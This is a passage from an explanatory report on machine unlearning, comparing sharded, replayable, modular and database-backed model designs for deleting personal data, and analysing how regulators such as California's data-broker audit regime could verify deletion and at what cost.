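Starting every sub-model from a network already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy. In one such test with ten shards, the accuracy of the top guess fell by about four points. But the provider cannot use the shards to delete any of the data used to train that starting network.

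Face recognition is probably one of the hard tasks, since a shard may contain very few pictures of any one person. It also complicates step 4, because separately trained sub-models produce lists of numbers that can't be compared with each other. The company would have to compare two pictures within each sub-model and then average the 20 similarity scores.

### Where to put data that people are likely to withdraw

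A provider can reduce retraining by choosing where records go. If it scatters Marta's eight photographs at random, they will fall in six or seven of the 20 shards on average, and her request will require retraining on about a third of the data. If the provider keeps each person's records together, her request affects only one shard. This works only if the provider indexed records by person before assigning them to shards.

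The company can also group records by how likely it is to have to delete them. It could, for example, keep scraped pictures apart from licensed ones, so that a ruling against scraping would leave some sub-models untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated three countries whose residents requested deletion at different rates, and used those rates to sort the records into 19 unequal shards. This reduced retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

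Accuracy may fall more for some groups than for others. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that people from groups that models treat unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and warn that putting their data together could make predictions less fair. Shrishak cites research in which a record's probability of deletion was correlated with its class, and recommends checking accuracy for each subgroup after unlearning.

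### What an auditor can check in a sharded system

Sharding also reduces the work of an audit. If the company committed to the shard list before training, an auditor can confirm that Marta's files were in, for example, shard 7 and then examine only that sub-model's new training log. Without the commitment, the company could name whichever shard's sub-model took the least computation to retrain. The auditor also has to search the other 19 shards for copies of her pictures.

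Bourtoule and colleagues suggested that authorities could audit the provider's code. An audit would show that the program deletes data correctly if the company runs it on the data it declared. Showing that the company did so would require a log or one of the cryptographic proofs described earlier.

Like full retraining, SISA gives a weaker guarantee when people decide whether to request deletion after seeing a published model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend the guarantee to such requests. The provider has to choose the records for each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none.

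### Recording a run so that it can be repeated

A provider that wants a single model can instead record its training closely enough to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested this on language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. For every small batch, the system recorded which examples were in the batch, their order, the random seed, and the learning rate. It also saved the model's state at intervals. To delete records, it went back to the last state saved before any of them appeared, replaced them with blank entries that had no effect, and repeated the rest of the run.

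The result matched that of a separate run with the same blanks in every bit of all 2,775,208,960 weights. An auditor with the same hardware and software could therefore demand an exact match, which removes the tolerance that forged logs depend on. The batch records took up 4.1 megabytes, while one saved state took 11.1 gigabytes.

The provider has to announce in advance how it will fill the gaps that deleted examples leave in the training order. When Abdullah X closed the gaps by moving later examples forward, the weights differed from those of a run that handled the gaps another way, although both runs used the same retained data. An auditor who expected one procedure would wrongly reject an honest provider that had used the other.

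Repeating a run from the first deleted record onward often saves little computation compared with retraining. If training passes over the data once and m deleted records are scattered at random, the provider must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average. That is half for one record and 95% for 20, compared with 64% in the sharded example. If training passes over the data 20 times, a single record first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass, so the provider must repeat about 97.5% of the run. Data that people are likely to withdraw should therefore come as late in training as possible.

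These experiments covered further training of existing models on a single graphics processor, not the original training of a large model on thousands. They still directly support the fifth premise. If a model was trained in the ordinary way, without keeping a record of the seeds, the order of the data and a suitable saved state, this guarantee generally cannot be added afterwards.

Preparation can also help an auditor who tests a model's behaviour. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider prepares and stores extra data, which may use about as much computation as the training itself. The provider can then use these data to quickly predict how the model would behave if it had been trained without particular records. Auditors often have no retrained model to compare with the one they are testing, and these predictions could be used instead.

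### Language models with removable parts

Sharding is awkward for language models because every sub-model has to process every question. With 20 shards, each answer takes about 20 times as much computation, according to the cost formula in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide only part of the model.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-ons, one layer of the model at a time. The first add-on learns from slice 1 of the data, the second from slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record from slice 3, the provider switches off the third add-on and all later ones. The service keeps running without retraining, and an auditor who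 has the weights can see that those add-ons are off.

Deleting data from slice 1 would disable every add-on, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies with the slices in different orders and use whichever copy loses the fewest add-ons. They proved that the best deletion performance never requires more copies than there are slices. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights. The method covers only the data used for fine-tuning, not the data used to train the original weights.

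*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) describes a method that splits fine-tuning into smaller parts, training a separate version of a model for each client or collection of documents and merging up to 2,500 of them. Deletion required up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) went beyond fine-tuning with small add-ons by training large modules that can be removed later. Its largest model has 37 billion weights and consists of a public model and seven modules, each trained on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text, such as news or computer code. The public model stays frozen while a data owner trains a module, so the owner's data can change only that module. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

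The separation reduces quality somewhat. In a smaller version with four datasets, the modular model averaged 47.8 points on a set of standard tests. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

However, each module covers a whole dataset. If Marta appears in one news article, the provider must drop all the news or retrain that module without the article. Shi and colleagues also offer an optional last step that adjusts how the model chooses between modules. This step adjusts the settings for all modules together, using public texts selected because they resemble each owner's data. A provider that later removes a module should repeat the step, because the remaining settings may still be slightly influenced by the deleted data.

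An auditor should also expect a model to closely reproduce a few documents it never trained on. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics module in place. A public model that had never trained on any of these documents reproduced 0.1%.

Removing a part is less reliable when the rest of the model also trained on the data. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) steers the memorisation of repeated texts into particular neurons that the provider can later drop. Dropping these neurons raised the model's error on those texts to only about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorised them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable modules but still applies a light unlearning step after removing them. An auditor should therefore ask whether the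 design prevented the data from reaching the shared weights or only made this less likely.

### Keeping personal data outside the weights

A provider can avoid much of the problem by keeping personal data out of the training data and in a separate store that the model searches when it answers. Adding search to an ordinary model isn't enough, because the model may also have learned the same facts during training.

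In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) marked facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copied them into a database. They excluded the marked words when measuring the model's error during training, so the model learned to look facts up instead of reproducing them from its weights. To delete a fact, the provider removes its entries from the database. A model with 382 million weights trained this way had a factual precision of 31.9% when writing biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size.

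Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked 12,228 such deletions. They asked the model about each fact with the database complete, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With the fact deleted but the database on, it still gave the right answer 0.7% of the time using the original database, and 13.6% of the time using one they had filled with related entries. After they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, the model could find Washington, D.C. under the government's "seat".

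With this design, an auditor can check the weights and the database separately. The result for the weights is promising but not conclusive, because a model trained to rely on lookups may fail to answer when the database is off even if its weights retain some of the information. The tests also used only one small model, and the databases built for them held only a few hundred facts each.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to a store with about 2.2 billion entries. Each entry is tied to its source document, so a provider could find every entry taken from a page about Marta. But training ignores only the phrases that an automatic annotator has marked as facts, so any personal information the annotator misses still goes into the weights.

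*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) applies the same principle to what a chatbot learns about its users. The system keeps each user's information in a separate file and never uses it to update the shared weights, so deleting the file removes the user from the running system. The design assumes that the shared model contains nothing about that user, which may be false if the model trained on web pages that mention them.

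Marta's company already has half of such a system, because it keeps a database of the people it can identify. It could train the model only on pictures of people who consented and include everyone else only in the database. Deleting Marta's data would then be an ordinary database operation, which an inspector knows how to check.

### Limiting what the model learns from each person

A provider can also limit each record's influence from the start. Help Net Security's *Machine unlearning gets a practical privacy upgrade* describes EUPG, a method from researchers at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili. The provider first trains a model on a protected version of the data, for instance one altered so that each record looks the same as several others. It then fine-tunes that model on the original data. When a person requests deletion, the provider returns to the protected model and repeats only the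 fine-tuning, without that person's records.

In tests on tables and images, EUPG was at least as accurate as full retraining or SISA on most datasets. As *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explains, most of the work happens once, before any deletion request arrives. But the protected model learned from altered versions of the deleted records, so the method limits their influence without removing it completely. The researchers say the method needs further work before it can be used for large language models.

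Shrishak describes a related policy that combines differential privacy with scheduled retirement of the model. The provider adds enough random noise during training to limit each record's effect on the model. When somebody asks for deletion, the provider erases the files but keeps the model. Once enough requests have accumulated, it deletes the model and trains a new one on the remaining data.

Shrishak doesn't specify how many requests are enough, but a standard property of differential privacy provides a cautious estimate. If the limit for one record is ε (with δ = 0), the limit for k records together is kε. If ε is 0.1, the combined limit after ten deleted records is 1, and an observer guessing whether the model was trained on those records would be right at most 73% of the time. After 20 records, the maximum is 88%. A company that promised to stay within a combined limit of 1 would have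 to retire the model after ten deletions, and Marta's eight photographs would account for eight of them.

An auditor can check the noise settings, the number of deletions and the retirement date without examining any individual record's influence. The drawback for Marta is that her photographs still have a small influence until the company retires the model.

### Which methods the EDPB's expert considered effective

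The EDPB published Shrishak's study in January 2025, but Shrishak submitted it in March 2024, before most of the work on language models described above. The views in it are Shrishak's and not necessarily the EDPB's.

Shrishak writes that deleting the model and retraining it without the person's data is effective, and is practical for small models. Shrishak thinks very few of the methods that need less computation are likely to be effective, and names SISA as the best known. According to the study, there are also effective methods for some simpler systems, such as decision trees that store the statistics needed for later deletions.

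The study is more critical of approximate unlearning, which it says lacks strong guarantees. It cites Thudi and colleagues' argument that a model's resemblance to a retrained one does not show that the data are gone, and it describes membership inference as an unreliable test.

That argument applies equally to the methods the study prefers, so an auditor checking them still needs the provider's records. Shrishak concludes that developers should adequately log and document changes to their models, but doesn't specify what the log should contain. Shrishak also treats designing for erasure as part of data protection by design, which the GDPR already requires.

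### A checklist of records

The following list combines what the methods above require. The entries on shards and on differential privacy apply only to providers that use those methods.

| Record to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Index from each person to their records, including known copies | The provider deletes one file and leaves others, and its claim is true only of the file it found |
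| Source, date and fingerprint of each record | An auditor cannot tell a new photograph from an edited copy of a deleted one |
| Commitment to each dataset version, made before training | The provider can change the list after a complaint |
| The retained training data | The provider cannot retrain and must delete the whole model or rely on approximate methods |
| Shard and slice of each record, fixed before training | The provider must treat every sub-model as affected |
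| Order of the data, random seeds, learning rates, software and hardware | Nobody can repeat the run exactly, so the auditor must allow a tolerance that may let a forged log pass |
| Initial weights and saved states, with dates | Retraining has to start from the beginning, and the log may omit earlier training on the deleted data |
| Family tree of models, including copies and models trained to imitate others | A descendant of the old model stays in use |
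| For differential privacy: the noise settings, the value of ε and the number of deletions so far | Nobody can tell when the model is due for retirement |
| For each request: the records removed, the method and its settings, and the fingerprints of the old and new models | An auditor cannot connect the deletion claim to the model that now answers customers |

The checklist creates a new privacy problem, because an index of people is personal data. Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers in the training log with pseudonyms that only the holder of a secret key can link to a person. The provider can then show that an entry was blanked out without keeping Marta's name beside it.

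## Running audits of deletion

A provider can keep every record on this checklist without ever showing them to anyone. To enforce deletion, an authority has to decide who inspects the provider, what the inspectors may see, how often they visit, whether they give notice, and what the fine is for a breach. Weak tests can deter a provider if the authority repeats them and sets a high enough fine, but repeating them also leads to more false accusations.

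### The arithmetic of weak tests

Suppose a test catches an ignored deletion only 20% of the time. Ten independent tests all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so together they catch it 89% of the time. If Marta's company saves $2 million by not complying, cheating stops paying when

0.893 × fine > $2 million

fine > $2.24 million

This assumes that the company keeps the $2 million after the authority catches it. If the authority also makes it carry out the deletion, the company loses that saving, and any fine above $0.24 million is enough.

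The calculation also assumes that the company is certain to be audited. If the authority audits one provider in 20 each year, the chance of catching a breach that year falls to 4.5%. Without a forced deletion, the fine would then have to exceed about $45 million. The GDPR allows a fine of that size only for companies with an annual turnover above roughly $1.1 billion.

Running more tests also raises the chance of a false accusation. If each test wrongly flags 1% of honest providers and a single failure counts as a breach, ten tests would wrongly flag about 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If 50 of 1,000 providers ignore deletion requests, the audits would catch 45 of them but also flag 91 honest providers, about two thirds of all those flagged.

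These mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a company that complies may still have to pay. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the chance of a fine. Here it raises that chance from 9.6% to 89.3%, so the fine has to exceed $2.51 million, instead of $2.24 million, to deter cheating.

An authority can reduce false accusations by requiring two failures out of ten, or by treating one failure as a reason to examine the training log and the weights before it accuses anyone. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that this examination confirms 90% of the real breaches and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms.

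| Rule | Breaches caught | Honest providers accused | Accused among 1,000 providers, 50 of them in breach | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in ten tests | 89% | 9.6% | 45 guilty, 91 honest | $2.51 million |
| Two failures in ten tests | 62% | 0.4% | 31 guilty, 4 honest | $3.23 million |
| One failure, then a closer examination | 80% | 0.5% | 40 guilty, 5 honest | $2.50 million |

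The closer examination works best in this example, but it requires that the provider kept the records and that the auditor has the right to see them.

### A game between provider and auditor

In these calculations the provider either deletes the data or does nothing. A provider that uses certified unlearning can also choose something in between by setting the value of ε. A small ε means thorough deletion, and an infinite ε means ignoring the request. Lin and colleagues model this choice as a game in which the provider picks ε and the auditor picks m, the number of tests.

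The definition of certified unlearning limits what each test can achieve. Let f be the test's false alarm rate. A properly retrained model passes with probability 1 − f, and the definition requires that

1 − f ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model passes] + δ

The unlearned model therefore passes with probability at least ξe^(−ε), where ξ = 1 − δ − f. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor has the best test this limit allows, that the tests are independent, and that one failure counts as a breach. Then

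chance of declaring a breach = 1 − ξ^m · e^(−mε)

With ξ = 1 and ε = 0.223, each test has a 20% chance of catching the provider, and ten tests together have an 89% chance, as in the example above.

The provider wants an accurate model. Model quality is −Gη²/ε, the negative of the error limit given earlier, so thorough deletion reduces quality more when the deleted share η is large. If the auditor declares a breach, the provider pays a fine and must unlearn again to a stricter level, ε₀. The auditor wants fines to bring in more than testing costs, and ε to be small.

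### Why more deletions can mean fewer tests

For a given ε, another test is worth running as long as it adds more in expected fines than it costs. When ε is very small, the unlearned model is so close to a retrained one that a test hardly ever catches anything, and the auditor saves money by not testing at all. As ε grows, tests become worth their cost and the auditor runs more of them. Eventually each test is so likely to succeed that a few are enough, and the best number falls again. With no false alarms, a fine p and a cost c per test, the best number is

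m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

It peaks when ε is about 2.72 times c/p.

When people withdraw a larger share of the data, unlearning at the same ε damages the model more, so the provider chooses a larger ε. Its deletion is then less thorough, which makes the provider easier to catch. Once ε is past the peak, the auditor can therefore run fewer tests and still catch the provider more often.

Lin and colleagues call this the "unlearning audit paradox". It arises only when the fine and the share of deleted data are both high. In their simulation, where a test costs 1 and ε₀ is 0.1, the best number of tests starts to fall once the share passes 4.5% for a fine of 20 and 3.7% for a fine of 30.

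However, the fall is small. The next table shows the solutions to their equations for a fine of 20, ignoring false alarms. The number of tests need not be a whole number because an auditor can vary it at random around an average.

| Share of data deleted | ε the provider chooses | Best number of tests | Chance of declaring a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
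| 4.5% | 0.13 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

As the deletion volume rises from 1% to 4.5%, the best number of tests more than doubles. From 4.5% to 25%, it falls by about 3%. With a fine of 30, it falls from 11.0 to 9.8. An authority would therefore lose very little by keeping the number of tests constant at high deletion volumes.

### Announcing the number of tests

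In the game described so far, the provider does not know how many tests the auditor will run. A secret number cannot influence the provider's choice of ε, so the auditor picks the number that earns it the most money after costs. The provider expects this and chooses ε accordingly.

If the auditor instead announces the number of audits in advance and keeps to it, the provider chooses ε in response. Announcing never leaves the auditor worse off, because it can always announce the number it would have run in secret, and the provider would then choose the same ε as before. Usually some other number is better for the auditor.

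Whether the auditor does better to announce more or fewer tests depends on how much it values money relative to thorough deletion. If it values money enough, it announces fewer. The provider then deletes less thoroughly, so each test is more likely to bring in a fine. With a fine of 20, a deletion share of 2% and the equal weights that Lin and colleagues give to the two goals, the equations give 2.7 tests instead of 6.2. The auditor's revenue from fines after costs rises from 1.9 to 2.8, but ε also rises, from 0.08 to 0.12, and the chance of declaring a breach falls from 40% to 27%. "More cost-effective" here means cheaper audits and weaker deletion, which is not what Marta would want from audits. An auditor that gave much more weight to deletion would announce more tests, and the provider would delete more thoroughly.

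Lin and colleagues report that announced audits raise the auditor's payoff by up to 2549.30% and the provider's by up to 74.60%. The baseline is what they call traditional risk-based auditing, in which the auditor sets the number of tests from the estimated risk and the cost but ignores how the provider will react. Much of the gain comes from anticipating the provider's reaction. Secret audits that do this raise the auditor's payoff by up to 1404.84% over the same baseline, and the provider's by up to 72.09%. Compared with secret audits, announced ones raise the auditor's payoff by up to 562.69% and the provider's by up to 41.25%.

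The auditor's percentage gains are so large partly because its payoff can be close to zero. When 1% of the data is deleted, the equations without false alarms give a payoff of about 0.11 for secret audits and 0.40 for announced ones. That is a gain of more than 250%, but the difference is only about 60% of the 0.5 that each test subtracts from the payoff.

The result concerns only the number of tests, so an authority could publish how many providers it audits each year and how many deletions it checks at each, while keeping secret which deletions it will check and which queries it will use. It needs that secrecy because a provider that recognised the test queries could answer them differently from ordinary queries.

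### How far the model fits real audits

The quality formula uses an upper limit on the error, not measured error. To set the factor G, Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 1,000 images and chose G = 2,000 so that the formula stayed above the measured error. For a deletion share of 2% and ε = 0.1, the formula gives an error of 8 on the usual scale, while a classifier that always gave each of the ten digits the same probability would score 2.3. Lin and colleagues say they wanted the general shape of the curve, not exact values, and their measurements do show error rising as ε shrinks. But because the formula overstates the error, the provider in the simulation has a much stronger reason to cheat than a real one would.

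The formula also implies that the error grows without limit as deletion approaches perfection (ε = 0). In reality, a provider can reach ε = 0 by retraining without the deleted records, which takes computation but reduces accuracy little when only a few records are removed. Lin and colleagues exclude this option as infeasible for large models. Their analysis therefore does not apply to a provider that sharded its data in advance or has to retrain only a small add-on.

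The rule for declaring a breach is also harsh. A provider that chooses ε = 0.1, the level the auditor would impose after a breach, still fails a ten-test audit 63% of the time. An authority could hardly defend fining a company for meeting the authority's own standard. The simulation sets ξ to 0.99 to allow for a small false alarm rate, so 9.6% of providers whose deletion was perfect would also fail a ten-test audit.

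Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, if all ten tests missed the same breaches, the audit would catch 20% of breaches, no more than a single test, and the fine needed to deter Marta's company would rise from $2.24 million to $10 million. An auditor should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as membership inference, planted marks and a recomputed part of the training log, instead of repeating one test.

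The model also makes strong assumptions about the regulator. It assumes that the regulator knows η and G, although Lin and colleagues concede that the quantities behind G are hard to obtain in practice. It also assumes that the regulator uses the strongest possible test, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit fell far short of the known limit even on simple models. Finally, it assumes that every breach the regulator declares leads to a fine. Lin and colleagues cite a figure from the campaign group noyb that only 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. That is far from the automatic punishment the model assumes, although the figure doesn't measure how often guilty companies are fined, since many cases may involve no breach.

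A fine can deter a provider only if the provider considers it when choosing ε. If a company has forgotten its back-ups, an audit is useful mainly because it finds the mistake. Raising the fine has limits even for a provider that does weigh its options. In the simulation, most of the improvement in ε comes before the fine reaches about twice the cost of a test.

Lin and colleagues compare their predictions with the EU, where some authorities have increased audits, and China, whose 2025 rules require less frequent audits. They claim only a qualitative match. This is weak support for their predictions, because two regions can differ for many reasons and the volume of deletion requests they assume for China is expected rather than counted.

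### California's audits of data brokers

No authority yet runs regular audits of unlearning, but California is about to require regular audits of deletion from ordinary databases. Its Delete Act, signed in October 2023, covers data brokers, which are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect and process these requests at least every 45 days. By that date, about 450,000 people had used the platform and more than 600 brokers had registered, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

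From 1 January 2028, an independent third party must audit each broker every three years. The law already requires this, but the detailed rules are not final. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, opened the formal rulemaking on 13 November 2026 and will hold a public hearing on 6 January 2027 (*Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations*, 2026).

CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a draft that the agency's board considered in August, would require the first audit of existing brokers to cover the two years to 1 August 2028, with a report due by 1 November 2028. *Delete Request & Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Rulemaking Recommendations*, Allen and Sabo's (2026) presentation to the same board meeting, instead lists 1 April 2029 as the date for the first certifications, so the timetable may still change.

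The auditor would have to test each step, from downloading the requests to matching them with the broker's records, deleting the data and reporting the result, but could work from samples. The broker would have to hand over everything the auditor requests and considers relevant to the audit. The auditor could not base any finding primarily on statements by the broker's managers or on the existence of a policy. An executive would also have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the auditor had received true information and full access. In the Everalbum settlement, by contrast, the company's sworn statements were the main evidence of deletion.

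The platform also lets the auditor compare the broker's records with the state's own list of requests, so the broker cannot remove anyone from that list. For each request, the broker must report whether it deleted the record, found it exempt, found no match, or only stopped selling the data because it could not tell several people apart. The broker must also keep a permanent list of the people who asked and check newly acquired data against it, much as Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol keeps deleted records from returning to a training set.

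### Who pays the auditor and who sees the report

Under the draft, the broker hires its own auditor. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the broker, do other work for it, or have helped build the deletion system under review. But the broker may hire the same firm for its next deletion audit, so the firm has a reason to be lenient. The auditor in Lin and colleagues' game has the opposite bias, because fines count as its income. An authority could avoid both problems by assigning auditors itself, charging providers a fixed fee and passing any fines to the general budget.

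A broker has to submit an audit report only if the agency requests it in writing, and then has five business days to do so, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. That provision doesn't give people who asked for deletion the same right, so the audit mainly gives the regulator evidence about the broker's process.

PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform* reports a fine of $200 per day for each person whose data a broker fails to delete. A broker that missed 10,000 requests for a single 45-day cycle could therefore owe $90 million. Actual penalties so far have been much smaller and for simpler breaches. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a fine of $36,400 for a broker that registered late.

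Brokers also pay $200 for every day that their entry in the public register is wrong, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that the law does not distinguish between honest and deliberate mistakes. This rule is workable for a register because anyone can check whether an entry is correct. But applying it to failed membership tests would punish honest providers for the tests' errors.

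### What changes when the auditor examines a model

Much of the Californian design would carry over to AI providers. An authority could keep its own list of deletion requests, draw the sample itself and give the auditor access to the weights, the dataset index and the training logs. California's rule that auditors can't rely mainly on managers' assertions would be especially useful, because a manager may believe an unlearning method works when it doesn't.

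A three-year cycle would be harder to copy. A provider may release and retire several models between audits, and the auditor can examine the retired ones only if the provider kept their records and saved states. The provider could keep these under seal, away from the running service, until the next audit is complete. But the saved states may still reflect deleted data, so the authority would have to set a date for destroying them.

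The auditor would also need different skills and a different standard of proof. A broker's auditor can search a database for Marta's email address and see whether the row is gone. The draft extends this search to "derived data such as inferences or profiles" but does not mention the weights of trained models. California's definition of personal information includes AI systems that can output personal information, so the agency could argue that it covers some models. The agency would then need rules on which tests to use and how many failures count as a breach.

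The draft also extends the audit to a broker's contractors and service providers, but not to its customers. If a broker sold Marta's photographs to an AI developer before she asked for deletion, the broker's auditor could correctly report that the broker had erased them, even though they still influenced the developer's model. Brokers must state in the public register whether they sold data to, or shared it with, developers of generative AI in the past year. Marta could learn from the register that her photographs may have reached such a developer, but brokers have to disclose only the type of recipient, so she might still not know which company to ask.

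## The case against a requirement: cost, feasibility and cheaper substitutes

Even if Marta finds the right company, it may object that deleting her photographs from a trained model costs too much, and that proving the deletion costs even more. Companies that train large language models have the strongest case, because their training runs are the most expensive and they often cannot tell which records concern a given person. They can also offer output filters instead, which are cheaper and may prevent most of the harm.

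### What retraining costs per request

If one training run costs C and a provider retrains once for a batch of N deletion requests, each request costs C/N.

The research group Epoch AI estimates C at $490 million for Grok 4, a large language model that xAI released in 2025. It multiplied about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague, but the order of magnitude is still current. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

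Smaller companies spend much less on training. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million (plausibly $5 million to $51 million) on the final training run of its video model Hailuo 02. At the three companies they studied, final runs made up 10% to 23% of spending on computing for research and development. The rest went mostly to experiments and other preparation, which a provider does not have to repeat when it retrains.

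N is harder to estimate. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 739,248 of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). These include all kinds of user requests, and many probably concern accounts and chats rather than training data. The bank Wells Fargo reports only 326 deletion requests for 2025, while Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* counts about 60.9 million uses that year of a tool that deletes a user's recorded activity. The table applies these numbers to both values of C.

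| Requests per year | C = $490 million, monthly batches | C = $490 million, quarterly batches | C = $18 million, monthly batches | C = $18 million, quarterly batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 326 (the bank) | $18 million | $6 million | $663,000 | $221,000 |
| 7,520 (if 1% of the requests to OpenAI concern training data) | $782,000 | $261,000 | $28,700 | $9,600 |
| 751,976 (if all of them do) | $7,800 | $2,600 | $287 | $96 |
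| 60.9 million (Google's automatic deletions) | $97 | $32 | $3.55 | $1.18 |

The cost per request varies enormously, but the provider's total bill does not depend on the number of requests. Retraining a $490 million model costs about $5.9 billion a year if done monthly and $2 billion if done quarterly. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its computing for research and development in 2024. Monthly retraining might not be possible anyway. A run of 246 million chip-hours takes 51 days on 200,000 chips, so each run would have to start before the previous one had finished.

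The number of deletion requests also depends on how easy they are to make. About 150 of some 570 data brokers in California received none from residents in the period covered by their latest disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. The state's central platform then let people contact every registered broker at once. More than 300,000 people had signed up by June 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and more than 500,000 by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). If a similar platform sent 500,000 requests in one batch to the developer of a $490 million model, retraining the model once for the whole batch would cost $980 per request.

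### The cost of deleting and the cost of proving

Much of this cost disappears if the provider was going to train a new model anyway, because it can leave the records out and pay only for finding and removing them. This works only if the provider trains the new model from scratch rather than continuing from the old weights. The old model may also stay in service for months, while deletion laws set time limits. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond, which they can extend to 90. Bogen and colleagues note that batching could reduce the number of retraining runs, but that a provider might still have to retrain the same model many times.

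C/N is also the cost of deleting data, not of proving the deletion. If the law already requires a provider to remove someone's data from a model, the provider cannot count the retraining as a cost of the proof. The proof adds the cost of keeping records and of the auditor's work.

If a provider has retrained a $490 million model and kept a full training log, an auditor would need about $4.9 million of computing to recompute a random 1% of the steps. If the provider used Marta's record in 20 steps and forged the log to hide it, this check would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one forged step. Checking 10% of the steps would cost $49 million and raise the chance to 88%. But large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, which could leave just one forged step to find. The chances would then fall to 1% and 10%. Even partial checks of a log are therefore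 expensive for the largest models, and a full cryptographic proof of their training is far from feasible.

Retraining is more manageable for smaller language models. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment by Eldan and Russinovich on a model with 7 billion weights, whose original training took 184,000 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, repeating it would cost about $370,000. Eldan and Russinovich instead used an approximate method to make the model "forget" the Harry Potter books in about one processor-hour, which would cost about $2. This price difference gives a provider an obvious reason to prefer the approximate method, and it is also the best reason for somebody else to check whether the method worked.

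### Which records are about a person

A provider can delete only the records it can find. Suppose a woman named Marta told a local newspaper about an illness, thirty websites copied the article, and a blogger retold the story without naming her. If the provider trained a language model on all of these pages, searching the training data for her name would find the article and its copies but miss the blog post. It would also return pages about other people with the same name.

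Better search tools would help, but someone would still have to decide what to search for. Bogen and colleagues ask what a company should do when a person wants their pictures removed from the training data of an image generator. The company could delete only pictures of that person alone, or it could also delete family photographs, or every picture in which the person appears in the background. Deletion laws tend to use concrete boundaries, such as everything linked to a user account, but developers rarely organise training data that way.

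Deleting the right records may also fail to change what the model can produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, yet the model can generate a close likeness of Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of him.

In their more troubling privacy example, a model may have learned about an illness from the records of people who resemble Marta. If a user then types in her age, address and other facts, the model may correctly infer that she has the illness. Retraining without her records would not prevent this, since the inference relies on other people's records and on what the user typed. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they advise policymakers not to expect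 large technical improvements soon.

These examples are convincing objections to a promise that a model will never reveal anything about Marta. A deletion claim is narrower because it concerns only the influence of specific data on a specific model. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be enough for some requests. If Marta's complaint is that a company used her data without her consent, it may not matter that the model can still infer things about her from data that other people agreed to share.

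Some later papers separate the two tasks similarly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats removing a whole concept as a new challenge beyond removing a given forget set. It proposes looking for the examples in a forget set that cause the model's behaviour. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) is about measuring the personal data in a language model to answer erasure requests, and *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) addresses the problem for models that handle both pictures and text.

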